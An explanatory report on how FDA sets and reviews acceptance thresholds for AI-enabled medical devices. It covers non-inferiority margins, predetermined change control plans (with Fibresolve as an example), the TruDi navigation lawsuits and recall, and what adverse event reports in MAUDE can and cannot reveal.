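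For the original MammoScreen, the margin was 0.03 in AUC, according to Innolitics. The software alone scored 0.790, and radiologists without it averaged 0.770. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference (software minus radiologists) had to stay above −0.03, so a higher score alone would not have been enough. With enough cases, the software could also have passed with a slightly lower score than the radiologists'.

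The margin affects the number of scans needed even more directly than a performance goal does. Suppose two bleed-finding programs both have a true sensitivity of 90%, and the maker tests them on separate sets of scans. With a margin of ten points, an 80% chance of passing takes about 142 bleeds for each program. With a margin of five points, it takes about 566. But a wider margin also allows more missed bleeds, and a device that is ten points worse misses 100 more of every 1,000 patients with a bleed. The maker should therefore justify its margin by how many extra misses are clinically acceptable, not by how many scans it can afford.

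Testing both devices on the same cases is fairer and requires fewer of them. Therapixel did this when it compared MammoScreen 4 with MammoScreen 2 on mammograms from 1,475 patients. The AUCs were 0.894 and 0.867, and their confidence intervals overlapped, but the interval for the difference was entirely above zero, from 0.002 to 0.052. Many of the same mammograms were hard for both versions, so much of the uncertainty cancelled out in the comparison.

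Innolitics reports that Therapixel aimed to show non-inferiority, but the interval lies entirely above zero, which narrowly shows superiority. The published p-value, below 0.0001, is too small for a test against zero, which would give about 0.03. It presumably comes from a test against a non-inferiority margin, so it is not overwhelming proof of improvement.

Without a stated margin, almost any result can be called "similar". For the CT program that FDA cleared in 2026, Aidoc compared the average time to notify a clinician with that of the predicate, an older BriefCase program. The new program took 49.9 seconds and the old one took 10.7. Aidoc calls the times similar in its summary because both are well within several minutes. That is reasonable for a scan that might otherwise wait an hour, but the summary doesn't give a time above which the new program would have failed.

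## What happens to the threshold when the software changes?

A passing result applies only to the version the maker tested. Makers often want to retrain the model on new scans, support another scanner or fix a bug. Some add AI to a device that had none, as the maker of the TruDi surgical navigation system did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so significant changes generally need another submission. Makers can avoid this with a plan that sets the tests and thresholds for future versions in advance.

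### A new 510(k) or a note in the file

Under 21 CFR 807.81, a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. For other changes, the maker records the change and its reasons and proceeds. The maker decides which case applies, and FDA may not see the reasoning unless it inspects the company.

Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker usually needs only to record a change that just strengthens cybersecurity or just returns the device to the specifications FDA last cleared. The maker will likely need a new 510(k) if the change creates a risk of significant harm that the cleared version didn't control, or if it could significantly affect clinical performance. For the bleed-finding software, fixing a crash would normally need only a record, while retraining that raised sensitivity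 from 90% to 94% would probably need a new 510(k). A maker may therefore have to keep selling the older model while FDA reviews a better one.

### Inside a change control plan

In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if they pass the agreed tests. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

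The description lists each planned change. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data, supporting new scanners or adding the patient's age as an input. The description should also state how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic and whether every hospital gets the same update. The intended use has to stay the same. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays is updated to detect pneumothorax as well. The new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one, but the maker still needs a new submission because the plan didn't include it.

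The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. The acceptance thresholds belong in the testing part, alongside the study design, the metrics and the statistical tests. FDA doesn't suggest values for them. In an example involving an intensive-care monitor, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within "z%" of the original's "y%". A real plan should replace the letters with numbers whenever possible.

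An appendix lists questions that a maker should consider: what clinical considerations led to the thresholds, how they compare with those for the authorised version, how the maker will determine the sample size, and how it will test that a gain in sensitivity doesn't cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. FDA leaves the maker to define "unacceptable" in its plan. A maker might propose accepting a two-point loss of specificity for a five-point gain in sensitivity, but it would have to defend that exchange before it saw the retrained model's results.

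If the new version misses a threshold, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That exception is sensible for a corrupted file, for example, but the maker investigates the cause itself. A significant change that departs from the plan probably needs a new submission, even if the software performs well. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it can no longer proceed under the plan.

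FDA also recommends that the maker test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. This largely prevents small losses from adding up along a chain of predicates. In the earlier example, with a five-point margin and 90% starting sensitivity, comparison with the original would stop the decline at 85%. For the same reason, the law requires a competitor that cites the device as its predicate to compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The baseline can change once FDA clears the updated device in a later 510(k). In that review, FDA wants to know how the current version performs but doesn't intend to re-examine whether the earlier updates were adequate.

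The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. This matters for thresholds because testing each change separately can miss failures that appear only when changes are combined. A version retrained for children and a version adapted to a new scanner might each pass, while software with both changes does badly on children scanned with the new machine.

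### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

FDA says that public documents about a plan should summarise the performance requirements for each change. The thresholds for one device, Fibresolve, also appear in a journal article that the maker's staff helped to write. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that is hard to tell from similar diseases and sometimes requires a surgical biopsy to diagnose.

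Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The patient counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

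| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 86.6% (188 of 217) |
| Version 2 | 44.6% (37 of 83) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 95% confidence interval, version 2 | 34.4–55.3% | 83.0–91.7% |
| Performance goal | Above 30% | Above 80% |
| Change from version 1, with 95% confidence interval | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| Largest drop allowed | 10 points | 10 points |

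Version 2 met both goals and both margins. The update gained three correct diagnoses and avoided three false alarms, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type of image the maker intends the product for, specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval extended down to 76%, so the study didn't establish a specificity above 80% for that group.

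A sensitivity goal of 30% would be far too low for software that detects brain bleeds, but it is easier to defend for Fibresolve because a patient whose disease it misses can still have the usual tests, including a biopsy. The ten-point margin is harder to defend, because for a device that finds 41% of cases, a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it used to find. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that they anchored the margin to the lower confidence limit of version 1's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%, ten points below the estimate. By that method, a smaller and less precise study of version 1 would have justified a wider margin, because its lower limit would have been further from the estimate. FDA's question about clinical considerations seems meant to prevent this kind of reasoning.

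The public record of the plan is also inconsistent. The paper describes the plan as part of the original De Novo authorisation, but FDA's database lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" as a 510(k) cleared in November 2025. The paper also describes the overall goals as the same ones version 1 had to meet. In Innolitics' account of the original study, the specificity goal was 80%, but the sensitivity requirement was to do no worse than a panel of experts, who found 20% of cases on thin-slice scans.

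### Few devices have a plan

Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. Public documents described the planned changes for 90% of the plans and a modification protocol for 83%. For 72%, they covered all four elements that the researchers looked for. The study didn't report how many plans gave a numerical threshold.

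The researchers call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and don't identify its cause. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of a proposal to introduce similar plans in the European Union, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee such changes. The count also leaves out plans that makers proposed and then dropped. If a maker can't resolve FDA's objections to a plan, it can withdraw the plan, and FDA can still authorise the device without it.

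### When an old test set stops being informative

Manufacturers with a plan may be tempted to reuse the same test set for each update. The bleed-finding software needed 108 scans with a bleed for one test against an 80% goal. If it were updated every three months, testing each update on new cases would require finding 432 bleeds a year and paying experts to confirm them.

A pass is weaker evidence when the maker has reused the test set. Software whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% has about one chance in 40 of passing by luck. If a maker tested ten such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%. Testing them all on the same scans would lower that chance, because the versions would tend to make the same mistakes. But each round also gives engineers another opportunity to fit the model to those scans.

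FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep their developers from learning too much about it, and how newer data will supplement or replace older data. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests makers could benchmark modified devices again.

Reuse also has an advantage, because it let the Fibresolve study compare both versions on the same cases. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues trained version 2 on other patients, but they acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation. The study is reasonable evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 on the reused cases, but weaker evidence that either version would meet the goals in a hospital today.

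Even a test set that nobody has reused goes out of date as equipment changes. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* notes that the scans used to test Fibresolve dated from 2005 to 2018 and that the results might not apply to newer equipment. To reduce this risk, FDA relied on special controls that include collecting data after sale. The test of version 2, published in July 2026, used the same scans, and the newest were about eight years old by then.

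Sensitivity can also change when the patients change, even if the software stays the same. Both versions of Fibresolve found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung function was still good. Suppose the software finds 12% of these milder cases and 60% of the rest. If a fifth of patients with the disease have good lung function, overall sensitivity is about 50%. If doctors start referring patients earlier and that share rises to half, sensitivity falls to 36%. A test on the original patients would still give about 50%.

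### Could monitoring replace the test before sale?

Measuring performance in hospitals would reveal such a decline, but no system routinely does this for all AI-enabled devices. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI that changes over time, points out that FDA's adverse event database also misses gradual declines. In September 2025, FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, including which metrics to track, where the data should come from and how large a decline should trigger a response. The request imposed no new duties on manufacturers.

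Three weeks later, on 22 October, the consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the Harrison.ai petition, which would have let makers with an earlier clearance rely on monitoring after sale instead of a new 510(k). Makers of triage software would need an earlier clearance for triage software, while makers of detection software, diagnostic software or software that does both would need one for any of those three types. Makers would also need transparency and training measures. The special controls would still apply, so makers would have to run the required tests, but FDA wouldn't check the threshold or the results before sale.

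The petition argued that US review is burdensome and poorly suited to technology that changes quickly. As a result, makers often offer only part of their product in the United States, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The law treats this kind of petition as granted if FDA doesn't answer within 180 days.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption went well beyond small changes to existing products and would have let entirely new ones, including those with novel designs and data sources, into clinical use without FDA review. The Radiology Business article *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* noted that the exemption could give companies more leeway in choosing their test methods.

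FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. It objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan, as Carey reports. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when a change had made the software worse. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false alarm without a biopsy. The agency concluded that it had no legal power to grant the exemption and that doing so would not be in the public interest, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*.

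FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to achieve some of the petition's aims. Under a PCCP, the maker still tests the new software and judges whether it has passed, but FDA has already reviewed the threshold and the test method. Both apply only to the changes listed in the plan, for one device.

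## What does the TruDi case show about AI added to a cleared device?

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System in 2021, the year before Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The public summaries describe accuracy tests for that function but no test or threshold for the AI. Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued, and one of them alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The companies deny that the AI played any part, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

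### What the AI added

TruDi doesn't need AI to locate an instrument and show its position on the patient's scan. A pad near the patient's head generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgeon also has to register the system by matching points on the patient's face to an earlier CT or MRI scan. The screen then shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

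The 2021 package added two functions, TruSeg and TruPath, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*. Machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan, and the software calculates "the shortest, valid path" between two points the surgeon picks. A surgeon could therefore be misled by a misplaced icon or by an incorrect label or path beside it. The distinction matters for the lawsuits because most of the injury reports Reuters reviewed describe a misplaced icon.

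### What the makers tested before and after

TruDi's predicates had no machine learning in their published descriptions. Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* (2018) shows that FDA cleared Acclarent's earlier navigation system in March 2018 for sinus procedures only, with the CARTO ENT Navigation System as its predicate. TruDi V2, cleared in January 2020, extended the use to surgery at the base of the skull. Its main predicate was Acclarent's earlier system, and its second was a system from the German company Fiagon. V2 was the predicate for V3, which FDA cleared in July 2023, four weeks after receiving the application.

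The makers measured position error on a test bench, against a highly accurate robot, and in a simulated operation that included registration. The table gives average errors, with standard deviations in brackets, from the summaries that Innolitics reproduces.

| | Bench test | Simulated use |
|---|---|---|
| Fiagon (second predicate for V2) | 0.9 mm (0.34) | 1.79 mm (0.4) |
| Acclarent's 2018 system | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 0.63 mm (0.2) |
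| TruDi V2, 2020, before the AI | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 1.1 mm (0.2) |
| TruDi V3, 2023, after the AI | 0.55 mm (0.2) | 1.2 mm (0.2) |

The error in simulated use nearly doubled over two clearances, from 0.63 to 1.2 mm, which is an example of the drift that comparison with a predicate allows. However, most of the increase came before the AI was added, and the tests may have differed, since V2 covers more of the head. Both versions of TruDi also had a fixed accuracy specification of 2 mm RMS (root mean square, the square root of the average squared error), and an average of 1.2 mm is well within it.

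The limit is less strict than it sounds, because RMS is a kind of average. If nine readings are off by 1 mm and the tenth is off by 5 mm, the RMS error is 1.84 mm and the system passes. Errors may also be larger in real operations than in a simulated one. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery in a Real-World* (2024) describes a study that used TruDi 2.3. The surgeon who led it said registration should ideally be accurate to within 1 mm, but errors in navigation systems in general seem to exceed 1.5 mm in practice, and some surgeons report errors above 3 mm.

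The V3 summary has nothing comparable for the AI. Its list of software enhancements includes "segmentation manual editing" and "Path to Target 3D visualization", which presumably relate to TruSeg and TruPath. It doesn't mention machine learning, so FDA's keyword search for AI-enabled devices could easily miss it. The makers report that they tested the complete functionality of the software, and that V3 passed every test "in accordance with specified test criteria". Those tests may well have covered the labels and paths, but the summary, as Innolitics reproduces it, doesn't describe any such test, give a score for either function or state the score needed to pass.

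It is also unclear how the AI reached the market in 2021. The whole system appears to have received no clearance between V2 and V3, and a later recall notice links software version 2.3.1, still in use in 2023, to the 2020 clearance. The makers may have decided the AI was a change they could record in their own files without a new 510(k), or they may have received a separate clearance that is hard to find. If they relied on their own files, FDA might not have reviewed the AI's acceptance threshold before surgeons began using it.

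### The allegation and the denials

The two operations took place in Texas in June 2022 and May 2023. Each patient's lawsuit alleges that a carotid artery (one of the main arteries supplying the brain) was injured during the operation. The first lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The second alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", and that the company lowered its safety standards to get it to market quickly and set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology".

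Acclarent has denied the allegations in both suits, saying in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The V2 summary supports the manufacturing claim, naming Biosense Webster (Israel), another Johnson & Johnson company, as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury.

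Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations, including the 80% goal. A protective order covers the material filed to support the second suit, so outsiders can't check whether the figure comes from an engineering document, an email or someone's memory.

The one published ruling is about procedure, and the court did not consider whether the AI was at fault. Before suing, the first patient asked a Texas court to order Acclarent to give evidence about who had supplied the AI and how the company had decided to include it. The patient's lawyer wanted to know who had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses". The trial court granted the order, but an appeals court overturned it in June 2024. Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote for the appeals court that the patient had not shown why the benefit of questioning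 the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden.

That dispute nearly settled how the AI reached the market. Acclarent's lawyers offered a sworn statement that would name the supplier and say whether FDA had approved the AI, but the patient turned it down and pressed for the fuller evidence, according to Bishop's *AI Litigation Update*. Both suits were still open when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. That month a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve a dispute about evidence themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). The notice doesn't name the parties, but the description fits the second TruDi case.

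### What would "80% accuracy" measure?

If the allegation is true, the 80% figure was not unusual, since it is also the most common published threshold for sensitivity and specificity. But whether it was reckless or reasonable depends on what the software had to get right 80% of the time, which the quoted passage doesn't specify.

If the figure refers to anatomy labels, its meaning depends on what the testers measured. On a scan where an artery takes up 1% of the image, software that misses the artery can still label 99% of the image correctly. If testers count whole structures, 80% could mean that two of every ten structures are wrong in every patient, or that all ten are right in four patients out of five. If "accuracy" means Dice overlap with an expert's outline, 0.80 would be above the median threshold of 0.69 that Innolitics found across AI-enabled devices. An outline that is slightly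 too large around a sinus is also a much smaller problem than one that leaves out part of an artery.

For path planning, 80% might be the share of suggested paths that avoid bone and blood vessels, in which case one path in five would run through one or the other. A surgeon would probably notice a path through solid bone, but might not notice one that passes a millimetre too close to an artery. Or 80% might be how often the software picked the same path as an expert, and many of the "errors" could then be safe routes.

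The 80% figure would be alarming if it referred to instrument position. If 80% of readings were within 2 mm of the true position, the other 20% could be off by 3 mm or by 10 mm. This is the least likely interpretation, because the makers state position accuracy in millimetres. According to Innolitics, the TruDi Probe, an instrument used with the system, had to have an error of 2 mm RMS or less, with 95% confidence, across the whole space in which the system tracks instruments.

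The alleged figure was also a "goal", which could mean an acceptance threshold or an early target that engineers later raised. The observed result might have been 81% or 97%.

### From a tolerable injury rate to a threshold

One way to judge an 80% goal is to start from the injuries it could cause. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The maker works out how each fault could lead to harm, estimates the risk, compares it with limits set in advance and reduces it where necessary. The standard doesn't set those limits or prescribe a formula for AI, but a maker can use the same chain of events to calculate a threshold:

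injury rate = error rate × share of errors not caught × share of uncaught errors that injure

A hypothetical navigation product has an AI component that labels an artery once per operation and gets it wrong 20% of the time, making 200 errors in 1,000 operations. If surgeons catch 95% of these errors, the 190 they catch do no harm, and 10 operations (1%) go ahead with an uncaught error. If one in 20 uncaught errors injures the patient, there is one injury per 2,000 operations.

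Now suppose that the maker has decided, from the severity of the injury and the benefit of the product, that it can tolerate one such injury in 10,000 operations. Turning the formula round gives the largest acceptable error rate:

error rate = tolerable injury rate ÷ (share not caught × share that injure)

If 95% of errors are caught, the AI component's maximum error rate is 0.0001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.05), or 4%, so its acceptance threshold should be 96% accuracy. The next table varies only the catch rate.

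| Errors the surgeon catches | Operations with an uncaught error, if the AI is 80% accurate | Injuries per 10,000 operations | Accuracy needed for 1 injury per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 1 | 80% |
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 96% |
| 90% | 2% | 10 | 98% |
| 80% | 4% | 20 | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 99.6% |

In this example, 80% accuracy is good enough if surgeons catch 99 errors in 100, but far too low if they catch half. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% doubles the number of uncaught errors, as does a rise in the AI's error rate from 20% to 40%. The catch rate therefore matters as much as the model's accuracy, and a manufacturer that relies on a high catch rate should measure it in a study with surgeons.

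The catch rate is hard to measure well. Surgeons in a study know that the software may be wrong, but surgeons who have seen it get 200 cases right may stop checking. Surgeons may also miss more errors in the kinds of patients where the AI is wrong most often. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have unusual anatomy, perhaps from earlier surgery. The AI is wrong in 65 of these patients and in 135 of the other 900, so its overall error rate is still 20%. If surgeons catch 75% of the errors in the unusual patients and 95% in the others, about 23 errors get through. A maker that measured the catch rate only on ordinary patients would expect 10.

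The risk per operation also depends on how many paths the surgeon asks for. If the surgeon asks for five, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an uncaught error, the chance of at least one such error is nearly 5%. A serious analysis would also set a separate threshold for each type of error, because misplacing an artery can cause a stroke, while misplacing a sinus wall may only waste time.

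To put the lower end of a 95% confidence interval above 99%, the maker would need at least 368 cases without an error. A threshold of 80% or 96% takes far fewer cases to meet, so makers have a reason to assume a high catch rate, which would justify a lower threshold. Nothing public shows whether TruDi's makers did a calculation like this, or what catch rate they assumed if they did.

### Eight reports before, at least 100 after

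In roughly TruDi's first three years on the market, FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another reported case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull.

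Reports rose from under 3 a year over roughly three years to about 25 a year over roughly four, a ninefold increase. That is too large to be chance, but other explanations besides the AI are harder to rule out.

The biggest unknown is how many operations used TruDi before and after the AI was added, and those numbers don't appear to be public. If surgeons used it in 8,000 operations before and 100,000 after, the rate was one report per 1,000 operations in both periods. The 2023 recall covered 141 systems, which gives a rough sense of scale. If that was the average number in use after the AI was added, and each system was used in as many operations a year as before, growth alone would explain the whole increase in reports only if about 15 systems had been in use earlier. That is possible for a new product, but sales records would be needed to check it.

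Reporting habits may also have changed. The recall letter of September 2023 asked hospitals to tell the company about any problems, and lawsuits tend to prompt reports. FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Apart from the AI, V3 supports more instruments than earlier versions and has a redesigned hub for connecting them. FDA cleared the device for skull-base surgery in 2020, so surgeons may have been using it in riskier operations by the time the AI was in use.

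If anything, the reports point away from the AI, but they don't rule it out. Most of the alleged injuries involved wrong information about where an instrument was, and the magnetic tracking and the registration determine that location. However, adding the AI meant changing the software, and a change in one part of a program can break another. A surgeon who followed a bad path might also report afterwards that the system showed the wrong location.

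The reports do justify an investigation with better data. Integra or FDA could compare reports per 1,000 operations over the same months for systems with and without the AI package, and check the software logs to see whether the AI functions were on when something went wrong. If the two groups had similar rates, the case against the AI would be much weaker.

### The curette recall

TruDi's software has one documented fault. On 21 September 2023, Acclarent wrote to customers that the on-screen position of the tip of a TruDi curette, a scraping instrument, did not match its real position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the record of recall Z-0127-2024, lists the possible results as longer surgery, a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they installed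 software version 2.3.2.

FDA lists the cause of the recall as "Software Design Change". The record doesn't mention AI. The fault affected one type of instrument with particular versions of the software, which looks more like an error in how the program handled that instrument than a bad prediction about anatomy. FDA can still revise the listed cause until it closes the recall. The recall also doesn't explain the two strokes, because it covers the curette, and both lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon used a balloon to widen the sinuses.

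No threshold for the AI component would have caught this fault, because the labels could have been 99% accurate while the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. To find the fault before release, the makers would have had to test the updated software with every instrument it supports and apply the 2 mm limit to each.

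## What do adverse event reports and recalls show?

Adverse event reports and recalls are the main public records of how AI-enabled devices behave after sale. They can reveal broken equipment, software bugs and misuse, but they rarely contain enough information to work out how often the AI component is wrong. As the TruDi case suggests, this makes them a poor guide to whether an acceptance threshold was high enough.

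### Who has to report what

FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, determines who has to report. The table is based on the summary in FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

| | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To FDA | To FDA | To FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
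| Importer | To FDA and the manufacturer | To FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | To FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |
| Clinician, patient or consumer | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The duty to report applies as soon as information "reasonably suggests" that the device may have contributed to the harm, so a report isn't an admission of fault. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, but only five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

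Suppose the bleed-finding software fails to flag a scan, a radiologist finds the bleed an hour later, and the patient recovers. The hospital has no duty to report this, and if nobody tells the maker, there will be no report. If the maker does find out, it has to decide whether the miss was a malfunction and whether a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* calls adverse event reporting a "passive surveillance system", meaning that the agency waits for others to send in reports. The system also lacks data on how often people use each device. For that reason, FDA's guide to the data, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, warns against using the reports alone to calculate how often a problem occurs or to compare two devices.

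FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, and many are late or incomplete. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days and about 14% later. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

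Some companies may also summarise several events in one report. FDA announced in 2019 that it was ending its main programme for such reports, but Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports that it has continued the practice through undisclosed exemptions. Kenner describes a study in *The BMJ*, which found that 57% of these summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem, though the two groups may overlap. Companies had also labelled 11% as describing a single event when they covered more, which hid nearly 12,000 events. These figures cover devices of all kinds, with no separate count for AI.

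In March 2026, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven databases, including MAUDE. The agency planned to add device reports by the end of May, but *eMDR System Enhancements*, its notice for companies that file electronically, later gave 27 July as the date for connecting device reporting to the new system. AEMS is supposed to publish reports in real time, whereas FDA updates MAUDE monthly. Companies' reporting duties have not changed. They still submit reports in the same format to the same address, although they have to stop using some old codes, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The announcements do not change what counts as a malfunction, so AEMS will mostly publish the same kind of report sooner.

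### When is a wrong answer a malfunction?

A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended. If the bleed-finding software passed its test with a sensitivity of 90% and then misses a bleed in a hospital, the maker can argue that it performed as intended, because it was known to miss one bleed in ten.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same problem arises with software that gives a probability. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be accurate, because one in five such patients should be healthy. An error can be seen only across a group of patients. If the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are far too high. But an adverse event report normally concerns one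 patient or one incident, so no single report would contain the evidence.

Even if hospitals reported every missed bleed, the reports would not be enough to calculate the software's sensitivity, because they leave out the bleeds it detected. MAUDE would contain six reports whether the software had detected 54 of 60 bleeds (90%) or 14 of 20 (70%). Only the first rate is above a threshold of 80%.

Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted implantable heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal heart rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, and it had told FDA that some were due to "user confusion". It declined to explain every incident fully.

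Medtronic already warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, so one confirmed miss could occur even if the product works as well as the company promised. The product could also be much worse, with other misses that nobody noticed, since a patient who feels nothing has little reason to check whether the monitor missed something.

Bad software may generate no reports. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a triage program that doctors find useless and start to ignore. Because the program hasn't injured anyone or broken down, neither the doctors nor the maker would think to report it to MAUDE.

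### What researchers found in the reports

Four groups have tried to find out what the reports about AI-enabled devices describe. The earliest group searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on 508 devices that other publications had described as using AI. It then checked whether each device with a report actually used machine learning, which left 266 reports about 25 devices.

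Two of the researchers classified every report independently, then settled their disagreements. In 218 of the 266 reports (82%), the main problem was getting data into the device. Most of these described equipment that captured no data, for example because a scanner arm moved on its own, a part broke or the machine stopped mid-scan. Algorithm errors were the main problem in only 25 reports (9%). They included a wrong estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries and a wrong prediction of ovulation by a contraceptive app.

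The share of algorithm errors is low largely because of one product. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and most or all of those 184 were about hardware problems. Without that machine, algorithm errors could make up as many as 25 of the remaining 82 reports, or 30%.

Only 18 reports were about mistakes in how people used the devices, but 10 of them (56%) described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device problems (13%). The first group is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Five of the 18 reports came from people who had a heart attack and used a consumer heart monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. The monitor looks for irregular rhythms and can't detect a heart attack, so its output may well have been correct. One user reported delaying emergency care because of the result. A higher accuracy threshold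 would not have helped these users, because the monitor doesn't measure what they wanted to know.

Many reports are too vague to show what went wrong. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25%) and that another 148 (about a third) didn't contain enough information to tell. If the AI contributed to every event in both groups, it would have contributed to 60% of the total. If most of the 108 events had another cause, the share could be well below 25%.

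Babic and colleagues used a larger sample, linking 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI-enabled devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. (The figure of about 950 devices in their abstract is the number on FDA's list at the time.) Manufacturers classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI.

A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes from patients' samples and a DarioHealth blood glucose meter together accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown by product code, in which the four largest codes make up only 776 reports (82%). The reports are clearly concentrated in a few products, but probably less so than the 98% figure suggests.

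A product can have many reports without being dangerous. Babic and colleagues note that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting, and that users caused some of the glucose meter's problems, for instance by using expired test strips. Conversely, a remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

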